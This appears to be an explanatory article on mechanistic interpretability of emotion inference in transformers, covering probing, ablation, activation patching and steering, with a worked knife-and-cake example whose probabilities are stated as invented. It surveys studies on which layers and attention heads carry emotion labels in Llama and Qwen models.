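# Where transformers infer emotion: layers, neurons and appraisals

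## What it means to locate emotion inference in a transformer

Emotion inference is the task of working out, from a description of a situation, which emotion it evoked in the person who experienced it. Large language models can do this. Given the sentence "A housemate came at me with a knife" and a request for one emotion word, a model can answer "fear", although the sentence names no emotion and no programmer wrote a rule linking knives to fear. Researchers who try to locate emotion inference want to know at what depth, at which word and in which components the network computes that link, and whether it computes intermediate judgments before the answer. Their work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

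Expressing an emotion is a different ability from inferring one. A model that answers "fear" has named an emotion, whereas a model that writes a panicked message from the tenant to a friend has conveyed one through tone. A model can label the knife sentence correctly and then discuss it in a neutral tone, and it can write a convincing lament just because a user asked for one, with no situation to interpret. Researchers can score inference at a single point, just before the answer word, but expression extends over many generated words, and a classifier or a human rater has to judge their tone. A component that matters for one ability may be irrelevant to the other. Neither ability shows whether a model feels anything.

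### The knife sentence inside the network

The sentence comes from crowd-enVENT, a collection of short descriptions of real events. Its writer reported fear and, on scales from 1 to 5, rated the event 1 for pleasantness and 5 for other-agency, meaning that somebody else was responsible. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) uses the collection to study ten openly available models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. The main prompt consists of a request for the inferred emotions, two solved cases (the birth of a first child, joy; the death of a dog, sadness), the new description and the word "Answer:". The next word the model produces counts as its answer.

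Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 3.2 1B, the small Meta model on which Tak and colleagues ran their most detailed tests, each vector has 2,048 numbers. At this stage "knife" has the same vector whether the knife is in a drawer or in an attacker's hand. Each position in the prompt then carries its own running vector up through the model's 16 layers. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, or the hidden state. Every layer adds two things to it:

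h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the hidden state at one position after layer l, a(l) is the output of the attention step, and m(l) is the output of the feed-forward step.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer of Llama 3.2 1B has 32 attention heads. A head compares the current position with itself and earlier positions, gives each a weight, and brings in a weighted mix of their information. The feed-forward sublayer then processes the sum h(l−1) + a(l) at each position separately. It expands the 2,048 numbers to 8,192 inner values, called neurons, and compresses the result back to 2,048. Across all layers, researchers can look for fear in 512 heads and 131,072 neurons. Each layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, so an early layer's output stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. This addition also lets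 researchers examine a(l), m(l) and h(l) separately, so a claim about location can specify a layer, a position and one of these three vectors.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The network therefore has no access to the knife at "housemate", but at "knife" it can combine the weapon with the housemate and "came at me". The colon after "Answer" comes last, so it can draw on the whole text, and the model predicts the next word from the final hidden state at that colon alone. Anything the network computes at "knife" must either reach the colon through attention or be computed by later layers at the colon from the raw information that attention brings.

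That is why most studies read the last token. Tak and colleagues expected the strongest emotion signal there for the same reason, and a check on the last five tokens of Llama 3.2 1B supported the choice. But reading only the last token can make an inference appear to happen in a later layer than it did. Suppose something like "fear" formed at "knife" in layer 4 and attention carried it to the colon in layer 9. Researchers who read only the colon would place the inference in layer 9, when the information arrived there.

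After its last layer, the model converts the colon's final state into a score, or logit, for each of about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Tak and colleagues kept only the scores of the emotion labels and took the highest as the answer, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely chose the writer's label without this restriction. With it, all ten models matched the writer's label about 40 per cent of the time or more, against roughly 7 per cent by chance. So "the model answered fear" means that fear scored higher than the other labels. "Panic", or a word that names no emotion, may have scored higher still.

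### Whose emotion the label records

Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger built the crowd-enVENT corpus in 2021 and described it in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions in Text with Appraisal Theories* (2022). They paid 2,379 native English speakers to recall an event that had made them feel a given emotion and to complete a sentence such as "I felt anger when/because". After three rounds many descriptions looked alike, so the researchers began asking for unusual events or excluding popular topics; people writing about fear, for instance, could no longer choose walking home alone. The corpus has 6,600 descriptions of about 20 words each, under twelve emotion labels and a "no emotion" label. Each label has 550 descriptions, except guilt and shame, which have 275 each. The writers also rated 21 statements about the event, such as whether it was sudden or whether their own behaviour had caused it. Tak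 and colleagues give the totals as 6,800 descriptions and 23 ratings, but *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025) gives 6,600 and 21, as the original paper does.

The label records what the writer reported feeling, which is not always what a reader would guess. Troiano and colleagues took 1,200 of the texts, replaced emotion words with dots, and had five readers infer the writer's emotion for each. Readers agreed with the writer 50 per cent of the time and with each other 52 per cent of the time. All five got the knife sentence right. For a writer who had finally mastered a song on the guitar, all five chose pride, but the writer had reported joy. For "Breaking up with my partner", all five chose sadness, but the writer had reported no emotion. A model that answers "sadness" for that text is marked wrong, even though it made the same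 inference as all five readers.

With labels this uncertain, Tak and colleagues kept only the items on which the model agreed with the writer, at least 2,700 for each model. This is defensible, since there is little point in looking for the mechanism of a task on items where the model may not be performing it. But the filter narrows what the results cover. Stock situations such as the knife attack pass it more easily than cases like the funeral whose organiser reported pride and which all five readers labelled sadness. On stock situations, a shortcut from a telling word to a label may be enough to get the answer right. The filter also keeps answers that are right by luck. If a model answers "sadness" too readily, the filter will keep most of the sadness items, including those the model would have labelled sadness whatever they described, and few items for the labels it rarely uses. Tak and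 colleagues acknowledge that some emotions had few examples left. Models are also harder to compare because each is tested on a different selection of texts. And because the errors are excluded, the results can't show whether wrong answers start in the same layers as right ones.

### Appraisals, or why guilt is not sadness

Troiano and colleagues collected the 21 ratings to test appraisal theory in text. Appraisal theory is a family of psychological theories that trace emotions to a person's evaluations of an event, such as whether it was pleasant, whether they saw it coming and who caused it. In the researchers' example, "The tyrant passed away" suggests relief and "my dog passed away" suggests sadness, though both sentences report a death. Theorists disagree on whether the evaluations cause the emotion or are part of it.

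Sadness and guilt show how one appraisal can separate two emotions. If a dog dies of old age, its owner is likely to feel sad. If it dies because the owner left the gate open, the owner is likely to feel guilty. Both events are unpleasant, but they differ in whom the owner holds responsible. Troiano and colleagues reproduce scores that the psychologists Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth published in 1985, which follow the same pattern. Sadness scores 0.87 on unpleasantness and −0.36 on the person's own responsibility, while guilt scores 0.60 and 1.31.

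The theory suggests a possible intermediate step between a network's reading of the text and its choice of emotion label. A model might first represent the knife attack as unpleasant and as somebody else's doing, then derive the label from those two judgments. It might also go straight from the wording to "fear", with the appraisals present as a by-product. Experiments on the corpus suggest that the appraisals carry real but partial information about the emotion. Troiano and colleagues trained a classifier on the writers' 21 ratings alone, and it reached an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.35, compared with 0.08 for random guessing. A language model that they fine-tuned on the texts alone reached 0.59. Adding the ratings raised that model's average by only 2 points, but raised its score for guilt by 10.

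### Probing

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model itself stays fixed. To probe for emotion, one records the hidden state x at the final colon after, say, layer 10 for several thousand vignettes, pairs each state with its label, and fits

ŷ = Wᵀx + b

For Llama 3.2 1B and 13 labels, W has 2,048 × 13 weights, and ŷ has one score per label. If the probe does well on vignettes it wasn't trained on, emotion can be read at that location.

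A good probe shows that a model's activations correlate with a property, but leaves open whether the model's output depends on that property. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that this is because researchers train the model and the probe in separate steps. *What do your logits know?* (2026) makes the same distinction between information that is available in a representation and information that has a causal role.

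A probe can score well on vignettes before the network has inferred any emotion. The word "knife", for example, strongly suggests fear, so a probe that picks up traces of the word in an early layer can infer fear even if the network has not. One safeguard that Belinkov describes is to train a second probe on randomised labels, which it can learn only by memorising, and to subtract its score from that of the first. He adds that this control suits properties of single words and that it is less clear how to extend it to whole sentences, which is a limitation here because emotion in a vignette is a property of the whole sentence. Another safeguard is to probe a network with random weights, since a probe can recover a good deal of information even from those.

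Keeping only the items the model answers correctly also causes a problem at the last token. On these items, the writer's label and the model's answer are the same word, so a probe at that token cannot distinguish a representation of the tenant's fear from preparation to output "fear".

A failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent (*Representation in large language models*, 2025). For example, Tak and colleagues found that in the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a probe with one hidden layer did considerably better than a linear one.

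### Ablation

Ablation, or knockout, tests whether a model uses an activation to produce its answer. Researchers set the activation to zero, or replace it with random numbers of the same overall size, then run the later layers and count how many answers stay the same. If the model stops answering "fear" when they zero the attention output of layer 10 at the colon, it needed that output for this answer.

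This does not show that the output carried fear. An activation holds many kinds of information at once, and ablating it disturbs the model if any of them matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. With the knife prompt, ablation might have removed the information that the text is in English or that the prompt calls for an emotion word. Even if the layer-10 output is necessary, it may not be sufficient, because it may be useless without what the nine earlier layers wrote. Zero is also an arbitrary value, and using it can put the later layers in a state that never occurs with ordinary text, causing damage unrelated to emotion. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average activation over a dataset a slightly more principled replacement.

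If a model gives the same answer after researchers disable a component, that component may still have produced the answer in the intact model. Some networks contain backup heads that become active when the usual ones are disabled. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect, so the disabled component looked less than a third as important as it was.

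### Patching, with a worked example

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as three runs: a source run whose activations the researcher saves, a target run with a different answer, and a repeat of the target run in which one saved activation replaces the original.

The source is the knife sentence and the target is "A housemate came at me with a cake". The probabilities in the table are invented. Each patch applies at the prompt's final colon in a 16-layer model.

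| Run | Fear | Joy | Other labels | Shift towards source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knife, no patch | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | – |
| Cake, no patch | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0% |
| Cake, with the knife run's hidden state after layer 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 4% |
| Cake, with the knife run's attention output at layer 9 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 39% |
| Cake, with the knife run's hidden state after layer 10 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 84% |
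| Cake, with the knife run's hidden state after layer 16 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 100% |

The last column uses D = ln(fear/joy), which equals the difference between the two labels' logits. D is 3.69 in the knife run and −2.86 in the cake run, a gap of 6.55. The layer-10 patch raises D in the cake run to 2.67, closing 5.53 of that gap, or 84 per cent.

The layer-3 patch fails, perhaps because the state at the colon doesn't yet contain information about the knife. Later attention may also copy "cake" from the earlier, unpatched positions and overwrite the patched information. By layer 10, the copied state is enough to produce "fear". The layer-16 patch must succeed because the final state determines the answer. When patching hidden states, the informative result is therefore the depth at which patches begin to work. Patching a single attention or feed-forward output can narrow the location further.

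In the layer-9 row, "joy" is still the top label. A researcher who counts only changed labels would record a failure, although the patch covered 39 per cent of the distance. Tak and colleagues counted changed labels, and in their comparison across models they replaced activations in five neighbouring layers at once because narrower patches had less effect on larger models. For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a continuous measure such as the difference in logits. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that the choice of metric and the method of corrupting the input could change the conclusions about the same model.

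Patching can locate only what differs between the two runs. "Knife" and "cake" differ in danger, in pleasantness and as words. The housemate acts in both sentences, so this pair cannot locate the judgment about who is responsible. Pairing the knife sentence with "I went at a housemate with a knife" would be better for that.

An experimenter who patches in only one direction can miss components that matter. Copying an activation from the knife run into the cake run tests whether it is sufficient to produce "fear", and copying from the cake run into the knife run tests whether it is necessary for that answer. Suppose "fear" requires two parallel components, one active for threat and one for lack of escape. Copying either one alone into the cake run changes nothing, but replacing either one in the knife run with its cake version removes the answer. If instead either component is enough by itself,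 copying one into the cake run produces "fear", and replacing one in the knife run changes nothing.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction v to an activation at a chosen strength β:

x ← x + β · v/‖v‖

The direction can come from a probe, for instance the column of W for fear. If the answers shift towards "fear" as β grows, the later layers respond to that direction. This does not show that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes. A direction that raises the output score of "fear" would, at a large enough β, make the model answer "fear" even for "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" (which its writer labelled pride), without involving the parts of the model that interpret situations. A large β can also push the hidden state outside the range that ordinary text produces.

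The same doubt applies when the direction represents an appraisal. Tak and colleagues added appraisal vectors at layer 9 of Llama 3.2 1B, which shifted the model's answers as appraisal theory predicts. They concede that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or that emotions may influence appraisals instead.

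## At which layers emotion categories become readable

To find the depth at which "fear" becomes readable, researchers fit a separate linear probe, ŷ = Wᵀx + b, at every layer. They then plot the probes' accuracy on unseen texts against depth, and this curve is the usual evidence for the claim that emotion sits in "the middle layers". A rise in the curve means the label is easier to read at that depth. Neighbouring layers may still represent fear differently, which the curve can't rule out because each probe is fitted separately.

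Tak and colleagues plotted such curves for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the hidden state of ten models, all at the last token. In every model, the hidden-state curve rose through the early layers and levelled off near the middle. In Llama 3.2 1B it barely rose after layer 10 of 16, and changing the prompt's wording or the number of solved examples did not alter that pattern. The feed-forward curve followed the hidden-state curve closely, while the attention curve was more scattered.

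*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that probe scores in six models peaked at 43 to 75 per cent of depth for attention output and 43 to 97 per cent for feed-forward output. The middle-layer result may therefore mainly reflect attention. But the ranges overlap, and the exact layer of each peak means little because the test texts were so full of emotional keywords that every probe scored almost perfectly at its best layer.

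### Present early, but not in linear form

In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe with one hidden layer also peaked around layer 10, but it outperformed the linear probe in the early layers. Those layers must therefore hold information about the label that a linear probe misses.

A toy case shows how an emotion can become readable to a linear probe only at a later layer. Suppose the hidden state held two numbers, u and v. Let u be +1 if the text concerns somebody the writer loves and −1 if it concerns a tyrant, and let v be +1 if that person recovers from an illness and −1 if they die. The writer feels relief when the loved one recovers (1, 1) or the tyrant dies (−1, −1), and distress in the other two cases. A linear probe computes w₁u + w₂v + b. Its scores for the two relief cases sum to 2b, as do its scores for the two distress cases, so no weights can put both relief cases above both distress cases.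 A probe with a hidden layer can compute max(0, u+v) + max(0, −u−v), which equals 2 for relief and 0 for distress. If a later layer of the language model does the same calculation and adds the result to the hidden state, a linear probe can tell relief from distress from that layer on.

In the toy case, though, the non-linear probe itself combines the information. Its success in an early layer means that the information needed for the answer has reached the last token, but the model may not have combined it yet. The linear probe's curve rises until layer 10, probably because attention brings in more of the text and the layers recode what has arrived.

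Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, used a small non-linear network as the probe at every depth, so their curves say more about arrival than about recoding. They built a corpus of about 400,000 utterances in seven classes: anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. The model Qwen3-32B classified 300,000 Reddit comments, rewrote neutral ones to carry an emotion, and wrote about 60,000 new posts. The probes read the last token at five depths, with these accuracies:

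| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (token embedding) | 14.3% | 14.4% |
| 25% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 72.1% | 77.6% |
| 75% | 79.8% | 77.0% |
| 100% | 78.8% | 76.7% |

Both models peak before the final layer, but the Llama curve is nearly flat after the first quarter. The curve covers only five depths, so its true peak could lie anywhere between layers 7 and 21 of 28. The chance-level score at depth 0 does not measure the words of the comment, because the last token there is part of the chat format and has not yet received any information from them.

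Accuracy in this study means agreement with Qwen3-32B's labels. The paper reports that Qwen3-32B also rewrote or invented about 52 per cent of the emotional items, and 77 per cent of those for fear. A model told to infuse a comment with fear is likely to use obvious signs of it. The early signal may therefore reflect emotional tone, which is easier for the probe to detect than what a plainly described situation made someone feel.

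Zhang and Zhong also compared final-layer probes with the models' own answers. The probe scored 71.7 per cent on Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 51.0 for the prompted model, and 80.6 per cent on Qwen3-8B, compared with 78.7. The smallest model's hidden states thus contained much information about the label that was missing from its answers, although the probe had the advantage of being trained on the labels.

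### How much word counts explain

A classifier that only counts words can often predict an emotion, so a probe's accuracy should be compared with that of such a classifier. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) make this comparison for Llama 3.2 3B in *From Encoding to Generation*. They took 400 short descriptions for each of ten emotions from EmpatheticDialogues, a crowdsourced collection of conversations about emotional situations. They fed each description to the model without an instruction, averaged the hidden states over its tokens, trained linear probes on 80 per cent of the descriptions and tested them on the remaining 800. Accuracy peaked at layer 11 of 28, was similar from layer 8 to layer 17, and fell towards the last layer.

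The layer-11 probe classified 63.6 per cent of the test descriptions correctly, against 10 per cent for chance. A classifier that used only word frequencies, giving less weight to words common to many descriptions, reached 54.6 per cent without the language model. Word frequencies alone can therefore match 44.6 of the probe's 53.6 points above chance, or 83 per cent. The hidden state adds the other 9 points, or about 72 more correct answers out of 800, which is too large a gain to be sampling error.

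A probe on the token embeddings, before the first layer, scored 54.5 per cent, almost the same as the word-frequency classifier. So the 9 points are a fair estimate of what the model's processing adds on this dataset. But at layer 11 the probe may be using a representation of the whole situation that happens to agree with the word counts in easy cases, so the result does not mean that the model gets 83 per cent of its answers from isolated words.

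Many cases are easy. One description under "afraid" begins "I was scared when I saw a mountain lion", and one under "furious" contains "I was pissed". But some pairs of labels are hard to tell apart even with context. When Bollepally and colleagues trained probes on two emotions at a time, the hidden state did no better than word frequencies at distinguishing "afraid" from "terrified" (60.3 against 61.4 per cent). It did better at distinguishing "devastated" from "sad" (75.5 against 66.7 per cent).

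*LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) probed three Llama models for six emotions in tweets. With all the tokens pooled, accuracy was highest at layers 0 and 1, at 79 to 87 per cent depending on the model, though in the 1B model a different classifier matched that score at layer 10. With only the last token, the best scores were 68 to 69 per cent, at layers 4 to 7. Word evidence may also explain the early peak with pooling, which at first seems to contradict the middle-layer account. Pooling gives the probe every word at once, whereas the last token holds information about earlier words only after attention has moved it there.

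Probes on early layers can also succeed for reasons unrelated to emotion. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes trained on very early layers sometimes scored highly but did badly when applied to the activations of later layers, and suggested that they had picked up cues such as sentence length. The failure to transfer is weak evidence for this, since later layers may encode the same information differently. Still, it is a reason to doubt that an early peak in probe scores shows where a model represents emotion itself.

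### How widely the information is spread

The 63.6 per cent came from a dense probe, whose training shrinks the weights but leaves nearly all of them in use. Bollepally and colleagues also trained a sparse probe, with a penalty that pushes many weights to exactly zero. It scored 60.9 per cent with 63 per cent of its weights at zero. It still used between 858 (for "lonely") and 1,318 (for "afraid") of the hidden state's 3,072 coordinates, far more than it should have needed if only a few carried each emotion.

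Information about each emotion is thus spread over many coordinates, and much of it is redundant, since dropping most of the weights lowered accuracy only slightly. The number of weights that the sparse probe kept is stronger evidence of this spread than the dense probe's lead, which is about 22 descriptions out of 800 and could partly be luck. Each emotion could still have a simple code, because a single direction for fear can have a non-zero component on every one of the 3,072 coordinates, just as a diagonal line on a map runs both north and east.

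Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also find emotion spread across the network's depth. They rewrote neutral sentences synthetically in different emotions and recorded each neuron's highest activation in each text in Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron counted as selective for an emotion if this value was higher for a text with that emotion than for another text more than 90 per cent of the time. In the first layer 76 per cent of neurons were selective, and in the last 76.3 per cent, with a maximum of 79 per cent at layer 26. Selectivity varied far more by emotion than by depth, with figures of 98 per cent for sadness and 48 per cent for fear. The order of the emotions along the main axis of variation also stayed similar from layer to layer, with an average rank correlation of 0.87.

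A first layer has barely begun to combine the words, so it is hard to see how three quarters of its neurons could reflect an inference about a situation. Wording is a more likely explanation, because the rewrites make emotion the main difference between the texts. Length could also contribute, because a longer text gives every neuron more chances to reach a high maximum. On human-written texts from eight datasets, where the differences are less controlled, linear probes on the same model averaged 47 per cent for English and 40 per cent for other languages.

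The flat profile is compatible with the rising curves, because individual neurons can respond to emotional wording at every depth while the last token's hidden state becomes steadily easier to sort into categories. Reichman and colleagues do show that the early and late layers contain some emotional information.

### A place or a plateau

Readability should plateau in a residual stream, because a label that has become readable stays readable unless later layers cancel it. The location of the peak on a nearly flat curve depends on noise and the choice of measure, so the layer where the curve stops rising is more informative. Bollepally and colleagues found that probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but the distance between emotions relative to the scatter within each was greatest at layer 13.

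That depth moves with the prompt and the texts. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, set out to explain why Tak and colleagues had found emotion in the middle layers and Di Palma and colleagues in the early ones. They trained last-token probes for six emotions on several datasets, with and without an instruction to identify the emotion. Some of their accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, whose layers they number from 0 to 31, are:

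| Texts and prompt | Layer 3 | Layer 7 | Layer 15 | Layer 25 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| crowd-enVENT, no instruction | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| crowd-enVENT, instruction | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Tweets, no instruction | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Tweets, instruction | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

With the same model and tweets, the best layer for reading emotion is 3 without an instruction and 25 with one. On the event descriptions, the instruction moves the start of the plateau from about layer 7 to layer 15 and raises the plateau by about nine points. Presumably the network collects information about emotion at the last token mainly when the next word depends on it. However, a longer instruction with the same intent left accuracy on the event descriptions at about 0.72, the same as with no instruction.

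"Middle layers" is therefore a reasonable description of where the plateau begins when a prompt asks for an emotion and the probe reads the last token, but a poor one of where emotion is stored. Even under those conditions, the plateau for the tweets began only three quarters of the way through the network. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that valence can follow a different pattern, strongest in the early layers of one model and absent until mid-depth in another.

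The best layer is later still under a stricter criterion, which is whether texts with the same label group together without supervision. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) sorted the last-position hidden states of 36,308 Reddit comments into 28 clusters without using the labels, then compared the clusters with the comments' 28 categories. The match was best at 76 to 94 per cent of depth in all seven models they tested, but it was weak, at 0.17 to 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Averaging over each comment's tokens reduced the match from 0.171 to 0.045 in Llama 3.2 1B, whereas pooling improved the supervised probes of Di Palma and colleagues.

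### What a readable label leaves open

Emotion information that is readable at one point may not persist. Zhang and Zhong had two models write replies of up to 512 tokens and trained a probe to recover the emotion of the user's message from the hidden state at a given point in the reply. The signal faded with distance but remained detectable for hundreds of tokens. Anger and fear lasted longest, while joy and surprise faded quickly.

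This may be memory, but either of two simpler mechanisms would also make the probe accurate. Attention can return to the user's message at every new token, so the model may retrieve the emotion each time instead of storing it. The reply can also reveal the emotion, since a long run of calming sentences suggests that the user was angry or afraid. Zhang and Zhong themselves link the persistence of negative emotions to the soothing tone that assistants maintain after such messages.

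High probe accuracy also doesn't show how much the model uses the information the probe reads. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) derived eight emotion directions in two small Qwen models. Scores along those directions predicted whether a tweet was positive or negative with 89 and 91 per cent accuracy. The researchers then removed the directions from the activations at one layer and had the models classify tweets themselves. Accuracy fell by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than when they removed random directions with a similar effect on the size of the activations. On sentences from film reviews, the extra loss was about 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

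Their task was sentiment, which a model can probably infer from many directions besides these eight, so the result doesn't directly apply to labels such as guilt or fear. Tak and colleagues tested those labels by patching hidden states in Llama 3.2 1B. A copied hidden state began to transfer the emotion reliably at around layer 10, where their probe performance levelled off.

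## How attention carries emotional information to the answer position

Copying the hidden state at the final colon transfers everything the network has written there, so it can't show which component delivered the emotion. Tak and colleagues therefore patched and removed attention and feed-forward outputs separately. They propose that attention in a few middle layers gathers emotional information from earlier words, and that the feed-forward sublayers just after it process that information. Their experiments support the claim about attention better than the claim about feed-forward sublayers, and don't establish whether attention delivers an emotion or just the word the model is about to output.

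### Copying one layer's contribution

Each patching test paired a source description with a target description that had a different label. *ICT Research on Emotionally-Aware AI Accepted to ACL 2025 (Vienna)* (Tak, 2025) gives the example of a guilt source and a sadness target. The researchers copied the source's activations at the final colon into the target run in several neighbouring layers at once. A patch succeeded only if the model then gave the source's label.

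Tak and colleagues did this for the hidden state, the attention output and the feed-forward output, moving a five-layer window up through each of their ten models. For Llama 3.2 1B, they also ran 200 pairs with a three-layer window and recorded whether the model switched to the source's label, kept its own or chose a third label.

In Llama 3.2 1B, hidden-state patches reached a high success rate at around layer 10 and maintained it to the end of the network. Tak and colleagues plot their success rates but do not give the numbers. *Whether, Not Which*, a later replication, reports a best rate of 75 per cent for this model on texts with emotion words.

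Patches in the last layers were bound to succeed, as in the knife-and-cake example, so the useful evidence is where patches start to work. Patching in windows makes that point harder to locate, because each hidden-state patch overwrites the whole running vector at the colon and only the highest patch in a window affects the result. A five-layer window centred on layer 10 therefore has the same effect as a single patch after layer 12. The true starting point may be a layer or two deeper than the plots suggest, and the match with the probes, which levelled off at layer 10, is less close than it appears.

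Attention outputs are a better guide to location because each contains only what a single sublayer adds. Patching them in layers 14 to 16 leaves in place everything the target run has already added at the colon, so it may not change the answer. In Llama 3.2 1B, these patches worked in layers 9 to 11 but failed in earlier and later layers, so information that determines the answer seems to reach the colon in those three layers. Feed-forward patches worked best only slightly later, and in all ten models both kinds of patch worked best mainly in the middle layers.

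Patching attention worked best at layer 10, where the fewest targets kept their own label. Some targets switched to an emotion close to the source's, which counted as a failure, so the success rate understates how often the patch had an effect. With 200 pairs, a rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points, so small differences between neighbouring layers could be due to chance.

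### Removing one layer's contribution

Patching showed that the attention output of these layers can be enough to change the answer. To find out whether the model needs it, Tak and colleagues replaced activations with zeros or with noise:

x ← (‖x‖/‖r‖) · r

Here r is a vector of random numbers from a normal distribution, and the fraction rescales it to the length of the original activation x. Zeroing an output removes its information but also leaves the later layers with a smaller input than usual. Replacing the output with noise keeps its length but destroys its direction. If both replacements do similar damage, the cause is more likely to be the missing information than the smaller input.

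Both clearly lowered accuracy at the attention output of layer 10, much more than at that layer's feed-forward output. When the researchers zeroed three layers at a time, layers 9 to 11 mattered most for both kinds of output. *Whether, Not Which* reports a similar effect in the same model, where zeroing the attention output of layer 9 lowered accuracy by 52.5 per cent on texts with emotion words.

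Above layer 10, removing attention made little difference, even at every position in the prompt at once. By then the model apparently no longer needed to move information between words to reach its answer. But the researchers removed attention from only one layer at a time, or three in the comparison across models, so other late layers could have compensated. Removing attention from layers 11 to 16 together would be a stricter test.

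Removing the hidden state at the colon severely impaired the model at every layer, but this doesn't help locate emotion because it also erases all other information at that position.

The researchers repeated the patches and knockouts at each of the last five tokens, which include the end of the description. Only the final colon showed a peak in the middle layers. If the model had summarised the description at its last word and then copied the summary to the colon, patching that word should also have changed the answer. The researchers did not test earlier words such as "housemate", which would be hard to do because two unrelated descriptions have no matching words to swap.

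### Window size and model size

In Llama 3.2 1B, Tak and colleagues compared attention patches over one, three and five layers. Wider patches transferred the label more often, and patches centred on layer 10 worked best at every width.

One explanation is that neighbouring layers each carry part of the information. In the invented knife-and-cake example, a patch has to close about 44 per cent of the gap between the two runs before "fear" overtakes "joy". If patching the attention outputs of layers 9, 10 and 11 separately closes 20, 40 and 20 per cent of the gap, and these effects add up, then no single patch changes the label, but patching all three closes 80 per cent and changes it to "fear".

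Wide windows are less precise, however. A five-layer window covers 31 per cent of the depth of Llama 3.2 1B, where every window centred on layers 8 to 12 includes layer 10. The same window covers only 12 per cent of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers.

Larger models needed wider windows, perhaps because they spread the computation over more layers, or simply because they have more layers. The replication supports the first explanation, since it found that almost no single attention layer was essential in its 8B and 9B models.

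The sharp focus on layer 10 may be peculiar to small models. The tests of single layers, token positions, the control task and attention patterns all used Llama 3.2 1B, as did the tests of different prompts, where the patching results held up even without the question about emotions. All ten models share only the broader result that attention patches work in the middle of the network and fail near its end.

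### Naming the first word instead

Tak and colleagues tested whether layers 9 to 11 are where Llama 3.2 1B collects any answer in this prompt format, not just emotions. They kept the format and the solved examples but asked for the first word of each description, so the right answer for "My dog died last week" was "My". Attention patches then worked best in the final layers, and the peak was less distinct. This rules out layers 9 to 11 as the place where the model collects all answers in this format.

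But the two tasks also differ in whether the answer is in the prompt. The model only has to find the first word and copy it, while it has to derive "fear" from the meaning of the knife sentence, which doesn't contain the word. The middle layers may therefore gather meaning of any kind, not just emotion.

A closer control would be to test the model on a different question about the meaning of the same descriptions, with a one-word answer that the text doesn't contain. For example, the model could classify each event as concerning work, family or health. If layers 9 to 11 mattered just as much for that answer, they would not be specific to emotion.

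Patching does not find a concentrated attention stage in every task. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports patching experiments on models that count letters in words. Patching attention restored less than 5 per cent of performance, and the effect was scattered over many layers, so the method does not automatically produce a middle-layer peak. But letter counting does not depend on meaning, so it can't serve as the missing control.

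### Which words the answer position attends to

Tak and colleagues also recorded which tokens received the most attention from the final colon. For every description and layer, they took the top three tokens across the attention heads and listed the most frequent ones. In the early layers, these were mostly parts of the format, such as "Answer" and the colons. Emotionally important words from the descriptions first appeared in layer 9, and the lists from there on include "pregnant", "graduated", "married" and "spider". In the last few layers, the colon attended mainly to itself.

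The shift at layer 9 fits the patching results well, but attention weights are weak evidence of what a head transfers. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector computed from the token, so a word can receive a high weight and contribute almost nothing. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measure both quantities for this reason in *Emotion is not External Knowledge*. The lists also contain "joy" and "sadness", the answers to the two solved examples. In the replication, such labels, punctuation and the start of the text ranked above emotional words.

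Tak and colleagues give no criterion for which words are emotionally important. Bollepally and colleagues use a stricter measure to study attention while a model writes a reply. They divide the average attention to emotion-related tokens by the average attention to the other tokens in the user's text. A token is emotion-related if its hidden state at layer 11 has a cosine similarity of at least 0.10 with the direction for the emotion. Researchers could compute the same ratio at the answer colon for each layer.

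### From layers to single heads

Tang and colleagues tested individual attention heads in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They built 600 pairs of prompts that differ only in their emotional cue, such as "I received a delicious cake. I feel" and the same text with "rotten" instead of "delicious". They copied one head's output at the last token from one run to the other and calculated how much this closed the gap in logits, as in the last column of the knife-and-cake table. From the heads that passed a threshold, they kept those that drew most on content words in 200 everyday dialogues. This left 4 to 20 heads per model, spread over early, middle and late layers.

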